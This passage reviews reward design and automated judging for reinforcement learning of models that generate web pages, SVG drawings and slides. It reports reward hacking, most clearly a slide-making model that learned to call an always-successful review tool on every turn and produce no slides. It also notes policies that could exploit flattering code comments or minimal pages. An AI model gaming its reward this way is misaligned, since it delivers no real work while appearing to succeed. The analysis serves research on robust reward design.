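When the reward measures only appearance, training mostly reinforces page A, which doesn't work, and the best working page has no influence. The formula favours B but still slightly encourages A. The last column shows the effect of adding a hard-fail gate like the one that worked for CogEvol's games. With the gate, training discourages A as much as a page that doesn't render.

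Page A's value is slightly positive only because D's zero pulls the mean down. If D had rendered and scored 0.55, the mean would be 0.5625 and A would get −0.1125. With a weighted sum, a page that looks good but doesn't work therefore gets its highest value when the rest of the group is broken, which is common early in training. Giving appearance less weight also helps. In this group, A's value turns negative when appearance has less than about 47% of the weight, but the threshold would be different in another group.

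WebVibe needs a hard-fail gate less than this example suggests. It averages V over many saved views of the site, including views that appear only after a click, and any view the browser can't reach scores 0. If there were five views and page A could show only the first, its V would be 0.18 instead of 0.9 and its reward would be 0.09. With the other pages unchanged, A would get −0.245.

### Cheap checks first

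When a gate multiplies the whole reward by zero, the order of the checks doesn't change the result, but it does change the cost. The cascade that Jiang and colleagues built for *WebGen-R1* runs from cheap to expensive:

1. A script reads the project's files and checks that the required files and commands are there and follow certain rules. A project that fails gets 0.
2. The system installs the project's packages, builds it, starts a local server and takes screenshots in a browser. If the build fails, the project gets 0.
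3. GPT-4o scores the screenshots from 0 to 5. The project gets another 0.1 if the logs contain no errors, and 0.1 if the model put its reasoning inside the required tags.

The first check takes almost no time, and its result is hard to dispute. The judge is the slowest and most error-prone part, so it scores only projects that have passed every other check. At the start of reinforcement learning, about 31% of the model's test sites rendered, so the judge could skip roughly two-thirds of them. By the end, 96% rendered, so it could skip very few.

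The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned it on 600 websites written by GPT-4.1, and then ran 400 steps of GRPO. It tested the results on WebGen-Bench:

| Training | Passed functional tests | Rendered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59% | 30.56% |
| Fine-tuning only | 20.08% | 30.69% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.23% | 26.82% |
| Both | 29.21% | 95.89% |

Three of the four render figures don't correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 101 sites, so the team may have left some sites out. Even so, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning tripled the share of sites that rendered and added nine points on the functional tests.

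The final model also passed 54.9% of the benchmark's tests of visual design but only 15.9% of its tests of whether features work. The reward probably explains much of this gap, since it gives up to 5 points for appearance and only 0.1 for clean logs. Nobody operates the site during training, so a button that doesn't work can still leave the logs clean.

WebGen-R1 tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the clean-log and format bonuses and got the best overall results with 0.1 for both. A large weight on clean logs tended to lower the functional score unless the weight on format was also large. One possible reason is that the easiest way to avoid errors is to write a site that does very little.

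### Groups with nothing to compare

Strict gates have a cost too, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout scores zero. Suppose WebGen-R1 had rewarded only sites that passed the functional tests. The original model managed this 1.59% of the time, so if every attempt had the same independent chance, all 16 rollouts in a group would fail with probability

(1 − 0.0159)^16 ≈ 0.77

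and more than three-quarters of the groups would be wasted. At the fine-tuned model's rate of 20.08%, the figure drops to about 3%. This is a good reason to fine-tune before using a strict reward, or to start with an easy gate and tighten it later.

Larger groups also make at least one successful rollout more likely. When WebGen-R1 raised the group size from 2 to 32, the functional score rose from 22.4% to 34.8%, but each request then required generating 16 times as many sites.

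Another option is to drop uninformative groups. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system that creates both images and code. Its image generator makes 32 pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language model scores how well each one matches the prompt. The system keeps a group only if its highest and lowest scores differ by at least 2 points out of 10, and it tries new prompts until it has 48 such groups. This rule also prevents GRPO from magnifying tiny score differences that may be noise.

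As the generator improved, more prompts produced only good pictures and fewer groups qualified, so the team switched to harder prompts. If the judge still returned no usable answer after several attempts, the system discarded the group instead of scoring the picture zero. Both rules would work just as well for rendered code.

### An agent that reviewed an empty slide deck

Penalties create another problem when one action is always safe. Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slides in up to 35 turns, with 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, creating a slide and reviewing the deck. The model received −2.0 for output that the system couldn't read and −1.0 for a failed tool call. A successful call earned 0.01 plus any improvement in the deck's quality score.

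The review tool always returned success, even when there was nothing to review. After 1,000 training steps, the model called it on all 35 turns. The model made no slides and scored 0 for quality, but received 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 in bonuses.

The bonus was tiny, but a small difference in reward was enough. Each group contained two rollouts, so GRPO always gave the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap. Beating a failed call by 1.01 therefore has the same effect as beating a review by 0.1. An honest attempt has to succeed more than half the time to beat a review, and most attempts were probably failing, since the average training reward over the first 150 steps was about −0.95.

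The training curve looked healthy throughout:

| Training steps | Average training reward | Quality of finished decks at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 150–199 | −0.66 | 0.724 (at step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.38 | 0 (at step 300) |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (at step 1,000) |

The version from step 200 finished 95.8% of its decks, compared with 70.8% for the original model. At step 300, the model took two useful actions and then spent the remaining 33 turns reviewing the deck. Kumar and Arunachalam recommend treating rising rewards and completion rates as signs of good training, but in their own run the reward kept rising after the completion rate had fallen to zero.

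They blame the bonus, the small groups and the lack of any penalty for drifting from the original model, but they didn't retrain with each of these corrected, so it's unclear which mattered most. They suggest penalizing tools that change nothing, or rewarding them less each time they're used. Like ReLook's penalty for bad revisions, the reward design made trying riskier than not trying.

### Measuring what each signal adds

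The training method in *WebUIProof*, called VisRL, makes it possible to compare several mixtures on the same tests. Its reward is

R = 0.6 · vision + 0.3 · interaction + 0.1 · code + penalties

For the interaction score, an agent finds the page's controls, chooses some actions and records the share that succeed. The code score gives small bonuses for richer code, and penalties include −0.2 for invalid output. VisRL uses PPO, sampling three programs per request at different levels of randomness and training on the best one.

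The table shows results for general web interfaces. The test score gives half credit for partial success and none for a site that doesn't build. The last column is that score divided by the share of sites that built, a rough measure of how well those sites did.

| Model and reward | Failed to build | Test score | Score among sites that built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning only | 56.3% | 26.1 | 60 |
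| Qwen2.5-14B, vision | 41.4% | 38.8 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all signals | 36.1% | 41.8 | 65 |
| MiMo-7B, fine-tuning only | 58.7% | 23.8 | 58 |
| MiMo-7B, vision | 51.4% | 27.1 | 56 |
| MiMo-7B, all signals | 40.2% | 33.4 | 56 |

The full mixture beat the visual reward by 3.0 points for Qwen and 6.4 for MiMo, essentially all because more sites built successfully. Among the sites that built, the two rewards did about equally well. On 3D scenes, where Qwen's code always built, the full mixture was ahead by only 0.9 points.

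Interaction tests may still be useful as a reward, because VisRL's tests were rather easy to satisfy. The agent bases its tests on the finished page, not on a list of what the user asked for. A page with one working button can therefore score 1.0, while a page with nine working controls out of ten scores 0.9. Training on this score does little to encourage the policy to add features.

Training on the visual reward alone produced attractive pages that worked poorly, while the interaction reward alone produced pages that worked but looked plain. With only the code score, pages built well enough but didn't look good or do much. The team also shifted weight from vision to interaction while holding the code weight at 0.1. This raised the share of pages that passed every interaction test from about 0.28 to 0.37 and the share that built from about 0.58 to 0.64, but the pages looked somewhat worse.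 The chosen weights of 0.6 for vision and 0.3 for interaction are a compromise, and a developer who cares more about function could reasonably choose others.

VisRL also uses a quick filter to reject programs with obvious faults, such as a missing export statement, before trying to build them. Without this filter, Qwen's build failures rose from 36.1% to 49.5% and its test score fell from 41.8 to 39.0.

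### Finding the part that earned the reward

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage, however the developer mixes the signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) introduces IR4RL, a method that credits each command in an SVG picture's code separately. Because a renderer can draw the unfinished picture after each command, IR4RL compares every partial picture with the target and credits each command with the change in similarity.

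Suppose the similarity is 0.2 and three more commands finish the drawing. The first adds a background and raises the similarity to 0.5, the second adds a correct button and raises it to 0.7, and the third draws a stray shape over the button and lowers it to 0.4. A reward based on the final picture gives all three commands the same reward, while IR4RL gives them +0.3, +0.2 and −0.3.

Each change also counts towards earlier tokens, multiplied by 0.9 for every token in between. This matters because an early command may make the picture temporarily worse while preparing for a later improvement. If each command has ten tokens, the last token of the button command gets

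0.2 + 0.9^10 · (−0.3) ≈ 0.10

so it still receives credit, but less than before. The system multiplies this value by 10 and adds it to GRPO's usual advantage.

Kaduri and colleagues trained OmniSVG-4B, a model that turns pictures into SVG code, with each kind of credit. These are the results on illustrations:

| Training reward | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO similarity (higher is better) | Length in tokens |
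|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 85.5 | 11,300 |
| Final picture only | 5.08 | 92.9 | 5,700 |
| Changes between partial pictures only | 2.27 | 95.9 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 97.5 | 2,500 |

People also preferred the drawings from the combined reward to those from the final-picture reward in 74% of comparisons, so the gain isn't limited to the measure used in training. Rendering less often made the results steadily worse.

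The evidence is weaker for TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. In a comparison partway through training, step-by-step credit alone reached a similarity of 81.1, barely better than the 80.9 from the final-picture reward, while combining the two reached 83.8.

The method only works if partial programs can run and drawn elements stay in place as the program continues. A half-written React app usually won't compile, so IR4RL can't score most interface code this way. The method also needs many more renders, around 300 instead of one for a 2,000-token program, because about 15% of the tokens in these SVG programs complete a command.

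For websites, WebVibe gets more detailed feedback from failed actions. In one example, typing "teacher" into a search box should cut a list from eight rows to three, but the browser can't find the box by its label and all eight rows remain. The system records the failed action and combines four screenshots of the original and generated sites before and after it. It then gives this evidence to a copy of the policy and computes the probability that the copy would write each token of the same code. The copy assigns lower probabilities to tokens that look worse given the evidence, and training moves the policy towards the copy's probabilities. The finished model doesn't need the evidence, so it runs as fast as before.

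The team compared four kinds of feedback on a 9-billion-parameter model, with 100 training steps each. On Vision2Web, where an agent operates the sites, the fine-tuned model scored 34.3 for function. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 43.4, partly because the render gate gave zero to unfinished pages, which the fine-tuned model often produced by repeating itself until it ran out of space. Adding a written record of the failed action raised the score to 46.7, adding one screenshot to the record raised it to 49.7, and using all four screenshots raised it to 50.5. The last gain is small, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any evidence of what failed. On the team's own benchmark, the written record and the single screenshot made no difference to the overall score, and the four screenshots added about two points.

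### Different rewards for different kinds of code

A single mixture won't suit every kind of visual code. NVIDIA's code models write charts, drawings, web pages and documents, and their training pairs a check that the code works with a quality score that depends on the task:

| Task | Check that the code works | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a chart in Python | The program runs | Match with the original picture |
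| Reproduce a picture as SVG | The drawing renders | Match with the original picture |
| Draw an SVG from a description | The drawing renders | Match with the description, and appearance |
| Rebuild a web page from a design | The page renders | Match with the design |
| Edit existing web code | The system can parse the edit | Accuracy of the edit |
| Reproduce a document in LaTeX | The document compiles | Match with the original picture |

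A drawing made from a description has no original to match, so it has to be scored on how well it fits the text and on its general appearance. Editing also needs a different measure, because a similarity score can give almost full marks to a model that returns the page unchanged. If a user asks for one button to change colour, for example, the original page already matches the desired result at nearly every pixel.

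NVIDIA trained models with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters this way, after fine-tuning them on about 4.7 million examples. One of the models beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, a larger model, on the average of five tests covering charts, drawings, web pages and documents. That result reflects both the fine-tuning and the rewards, so it doesn't show how much the task-specific scores contributed.

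## How far automated scores agree with people

These rewards stand in for human judgement, so they help only if they favour the pages people would favour. Researchers check this by having people and an automated judge rate the same pages, then measuring how well the ratings match. Published agreement ranges from barely better than chance to above 90%, partly because the studies compared very different things.

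### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of pages, or pairs of pages, on which a judge and a person give the same answer. It means little without a baseline, because a random guess between two pages matches the person's preference half the time, or less often if "tie" is a third possible answer.

Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

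Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually do. Suppose a judge and an expert each call 90 of 100 pages usable, and they agree on 88 pages. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

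For scores on a scale, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two raters place the pages. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pages and d is the difference between a page's two positions. If a judge orders four pages as a person does but swaps the top two, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and the judge has one of the six possible pairs wrong. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line.

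Experts disagree with each other, so the rate at which they agree is a better target for an automated judge than perfect agreement. If two designers choose the same page 75% of the time, a judge that matches one of them 75% of the time does as well as the other designer. A judge may match the experts' majority vote more often than the experts match each other, because a majority vote varies less than one person's opinion.

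### How a good ranking can hide bad choices

Suppose model A writes the better page for 70% of requests and model B for the other 30%. A judge picks the better page 65% of the time, and its mistakes fall at random. It prefers A's page in

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

of the comparisons. Over 1,825 requests, A wins about 1,022 times, and chance typically moves that number by only 20 or so. The judge is almost certain to rank A above B, yet it is wrong about more than a third of the pairs.

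Training depends on the individual comparisons. GRPO compares a few pages that one policy wrote for one request, and these are probably harder to judge than pages by different models because they differ less. As with a renderer's errors, consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If a judge gives higher scores to pages whose headings repeat the request, and all models write such headings equally often, the ranking of models stays correct. But a policy in training can raise its score by writing more of them.

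### Ninety-one per cent in one study, seventy in another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ArtifactsBench*, report two figures above 90% for their benchmark of 1,825 visual coding tasks, which ReLook's developers later used for testing. The higher figure, 94.4%, concerns rankings of whole models. The team compared its ranking with that of WebDev Arena, a public site where people see two models' pages for a request and vote for one. The measure is

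1 − (sum of the differences in position) / (largest possible sum)

In a ranking of twelve models, two swaps between neighbours would give an agreement score of 1 − 4/72 = 94.4%, while a random order would average about 34%.

For *ArtifactsBench*, several front-end engineers scored six models' answers to 280 requests without seeing the automated judge's scores, and the team took the median of their scores as the human verdict. Six answers make 15 pairs per request, or 4,200 in all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers about which answer was better in 90.95% of pairs, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79.41%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judge used to train ReLook, in 71.34%. *ArtifactsBench* does not report how often the engineers agreed with each other, so these results can't be compared with agreement between people.

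*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from individual votes in WebDev Arena and found them unreliable. Two of the authors re-examined 100 pairs and agreed with the original voter on only 53% of them, and with each other on 65%. Excluding ties, they agreed with the voter on 77.4% and with each other on 91.3%. Thousands of such votes can still produce a stable ranking of models, and so can a weak judge.

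The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 30 yes-or-no tests for each request, such as whether a user can type into the review box. Using these tests, the two annotators agreed on 89.7% of a sample, and they labelled 654 pairs. The best of 17 models, GPT-4.1, matched the labels on 70.34% of the pairs, compared with 84.56% for human experts. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 42%.

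| | *ArtifactsBench* | *WebDevJudge* |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Six models' answers to 280 requests | 654 pairs from a public voting site |
| Human verdict | Median of several engineers' scores | Choice by two experts, guided by a rubric |
| Ties | Treatment not described | 109 pairs |
| What the judge received | Code, three screenshots, a checklist for the task | Code, one screenshot, general criteria |
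| Best agreement | 90.95% | 70.34% |

Ties explain part of the difference. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 83.49% of the pairs that had a winner. The two percentages imply that it recognized only about 5 of the 109 ties and picked a winner in the rest. GRPO could turn many of these false differences into training signal. But removing ties also raises agreement among people, who agreed on about 95% of clear pairs in a small trial of the rubrics, so a gap remains between GPT-4.1 and people.

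Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the rest of the gap in agreement. When it scored pages one at a time for *WebDevJudge*, it matched the experts on only 57% of the pairs with a winner. Those pairs were probably harder to judge, because the team had removed pages that failed to load or came out blank and had kept mostly requests with several kinds of interaction. The engineers' pairs for *ArtifactsBench* may have included many obvious mismatches between strong and weak models, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't identify the six models.

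Checklists may also account for some of the gap. On pairs with a winner, replacing the general five-point scales with the yes-or-no rubric raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the annotators from 69.7% to 74.5% when it scored pages one at a time, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 53.4% to 73.4%. The comparison slightly favors the rubric because the annotators had used it to make their own choices.

*WebDevJudge* gives the more cautious estimate for training, particularly in its results for pages scored one at a time, which is how most visual rewards work. In those results, with ties included, the best model reached 63.9% agreement with people on the five-point scales, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 66.3% with the rubric. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may well do better.

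### What the judges relied on

In both studies, judges depended heavily on the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the engineers was 90.95% with both code and screenshots, 79.06% without the screenshots and 74.94% without the code. In *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4.1 scored 69.6% when it compared pages from the code alone, 60.6% from the screenshots alone and 70.3% from both.

This makes it harder to choose what to show a judge. Hiding the code prevents a policy from earning reward with flattering comments, but it probably makes the judge less accurate on pages without such comments.

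The order of the pages also affected the verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in both orders for 85.2% of pairs, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever page came second. Judging every pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie lowered agreement with the experts from 70.3% to 68.3%.

Most models agreed with each other on more than 75% of pairwise comparisons, more often than any of them agreed with the experts, so they probably share some mistakes.

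An agent that operated the pages agreed with people no more often overall, at 60.6%. To find out why, Li, Zheng and colleagues used 502 small tasks, such as clicking a tab and checking that its contents appear. When the agent reported that a feature worked, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed 30% of the features that did work. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, missed 10% of working features, but it was right only 72% of the time when it reported that a feature worked. Combining the two raised agreement on whole pages by only about one percentage point.

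### Judging design from screenshots alone

General models do worst when the question is purely about design. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested several on pairs of app screens that designers had compared. GPT-5 picked the designers' choice 55.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

Specialized models did much better. UIClip, a version of CLIP trained largely on web pages deliberately damaged with software, reached 75.1%. Adding human ratings to its training did not improve the result, which was 73.9%. The team's own model, fine-tuned to predict and explain people's answers about interfaces, reached 79.3%.

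Predicting what users will do is even harder. Bougie and colleagues also used 300 pairs from A/B tests, in which companies show two designs to real users and record which one gets more of them to take the intended action. GPT-5 picked the winning design 89.8% of the time when that design came second, but only 33.9% of the time when it came first. GPT-5 was right in both orders for 31.1% of pairs, compared with 44.3% for the team's model and 25% for random guessing.

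### When experts disagree at first

In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act as customers of British banks and fashion shops and recommend improvements to the websites. Three experts reviewed a video and summary of each simulated visit, then decided whether each of 43 recommendations was useful.

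GPT-5.4, the first judge, approved 43% of the recommendations that the experts had rejected. Instructing it to be conservative raised its kappa with the experts' majority vote from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 later reached a kappa of 0.591, while pairs of experts averaged 0.724. There were only 43 recommendations, so GPT-5.5 probably agreed with the experts on just two or three more than GPT-5.4 did.

The human figure of 0.724 almost certainly describes the experts' agreement after they had debated their answers, and the judge took no part in that debate. When the experts worked independently, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. They changed nine labels after the debate, which raised it to 0.72. Both judges look respectable compared with experts working alone, although matching a majority vote is easier than matching an individual.

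The experts assessed written advice about websites, so the kappas don't measure how well either model would score rendered pages in training. They show how much agreement among experts, the human ceiling for a model, can depend on whether the experts have talked to each other.

### Spreading out CogEvol's scores

A judge can rank pages roughly correctly and still be useless for training if it gives nearly all of them top marks. *CogEvol* describes this problem in the judges that score its interactive teaching pages. For 500 pages generated by a 27-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, the average score for scientific correctness was 4.88 out of 5, and 91% of the pages got full marks. GRPO relies on score differences within a group of rollouts, so a group that all score 5 provides no training signal.

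The judges' instructions had not defined what an ordinary or a good page looks like. After the team added a concrete description of each grade, the average score fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got full marks.

The team also compared the scores with human ratings of 128 pages, because lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Two models each generated eight pages for each of eight prompts. The new instructions raised the rank correlation between scores and ratings from 0.672 to 0.741. If both roughly follow bell curves, the scores ordered about 77% of pairs of pages the same way people did, up from 74%.

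The ratings seem to come from one person, so there is no measure of how well people agree with each other to compare the automated score against. The sample also mixes pages from a small model and a much larger one, and some of the correlation may come from telling the two models' pages apart. GRPO compares pages within groups of eight, but *CogEvol* doesn't report the correlation within those groups.

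Adding the interaction probe, the checks at other screen sizes and the hard-fail gate raised the rank correlation slightly, to 0.749, but lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.715 to 0.675. The team attributes most of the drop to 18 pages that the gate scored zero. The human rater gave 13 of them some credit, averaging 0.32 out of 5, because they displayed in full even though nothing on them responded.

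The gate deliberately departs from the human rating. Partial credit fairly describes a page with good diagrams and broken buttons, but using it as a reward would encourage the policy to write more such pages. The rater had already placed these pages near the bottom, so scoring them zero barely changes the ranking. It does affect Pearson's correlation, because the reward was otherwise higher than the rater's scores, averaging 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 against the rater's 0.25.

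### What designers' feedback adds

Two studies trained models on human and automated feedback side by side, and in each, one form of human input came out on top. For Wu and colleagues at Apple it was designers' sketches. Their 21 designers spent ten and a half minutes on each of four ways of giving feedback, and the team then used each kind to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Feedback | Screens covered | Other experts agreed | Result of training |
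|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six models |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No gain |
| Sketches (notes attached to marked areas) | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six models |
| Edits in design software | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original |

For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's advice, and the new version was treated as better than the original. A separate reward model was then trained on each kind of feedback, starting from a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human preferences. The code model generated 32 pages per description and was trained to prefer the page with the highest reward over another chosen at random.

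The other two of the six models were the original and one trained only on UIClip's score, a form of automated feedback. Training on UIClip's score improved on the original, mainly because the model learned to avoid obvious faults such as overlapping text. Training on sketches improved it more. Training on rankings, the usual form of human feedback, gave worse results than no extra training. Edits were the most reliable feedback, but the team had only about a third as many edits as sketches, which may be why sketches gave better results.

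This is an impressive result for less than four hours of sketching by all the designers combined. But the evidence is thin. Six members of the research team made 405 blind comparisons of screenshots, or about 27 for each pair of models, so the order of models that did about equally well could easily be due to chance. The winning reward was also trained partly on pairs labelled by UIClip, so it was not purely human.

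The team then used the sketch-trained reward on two other Qwen models, and both improved. The better one, Qwen3-Coder, beat GPT-5, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Even before this training, Qwen3-Coder had beaten the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder, so moving to a newer base model helped more than the designers' sketches did. The team didn't train either of the two models with UIClip alone, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the sketches.

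### Learning from recordings of users

The designers judged still images. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, asked people to use the pages. Their method, RELIEF, started with 200 websites, half written by Qwen3.8-27B and half by Inkling Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. The team collected criticism of the sites from four sources:

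- A coding agent read each site's source code without running it.
- A browser agent attempted tasks on the sites and reported problems.
- 24 users attempted similar tasks and wrote comments.
- Gemini 3.8 watched 355 screen recordings of those users, about seven and a half hours in all, and noted where they got confused or met a bug.

Another coding agent revised each site to address the criticism. The team then worked the changes back into the record of how the model had first written the site, so the model could learn to write the better version from the start. It fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each source of criticism, and had the copies build 14 new sites. An agent attempted 184 tasks on them:

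| Source of criticism | Number of criticisms | Tasks completed, Inkling Small | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 145 | 154 |
| Code inspection | 2,979 | 132 | 153 |
| Browser agent | 544 | 152 | 165 |
| Users' written comments | 341 | 139 | 159 |
| Recordings of users | 585 | 156 | 167 |

Recordings came first for both models, but beat the browser agent by only four tasks for one model and two for the other. There were about 13 tasks per site, so a single site could produce differences of that size. Qwen's recording-trained copy also produced valid code on the first attempt for only 9 of the 14 sites, compared with 11 for the original, although the team allowed up to three retries.

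People's preferences show a similar pattern, and it is just as weak. Six annotators used pairs of sites and chose the one in each pair that better supported a task. For Inkling, the recording-trained copy had an Elo rating of 1023, compared with 1003 for the copy trained on the browser agent's criticism and 997 for the original. For Qwen, the ratings were 1014, 997 and 1007, in the same order. Ratings started at 1000 and could move by at most four points per comparison, which kept them close together. By a rough calculation, the recording-trained copies won about 58% of their 80 comparisons for Inkling and 55% for Qwen, counting ties as half. The confidence intervals overlap, and either result could be due to chance.

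Feedback from using the sites was better for training than feedback from reading their code. Code inspection produced by far the most criticism, and in a separate test, revisions based on it repaired existing sites at least as well as those based on any other source. Yet people gave the lowest ratings to the models trained on such revisions. Li, Ge and colleagues didn't equalize the amount of criticism from each source, so the number of changes may have contributed to the low ratings.

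The recordings also relied on automation, since a model had to watch them and work out what had gone wrong. The same users' written feedback was less useful than the recordings. With it, Qwen completed five more tasks than before, but Inkling completed six fewer. For both models, the written feedback was less effective than the browser agent's criticism, which required no users.
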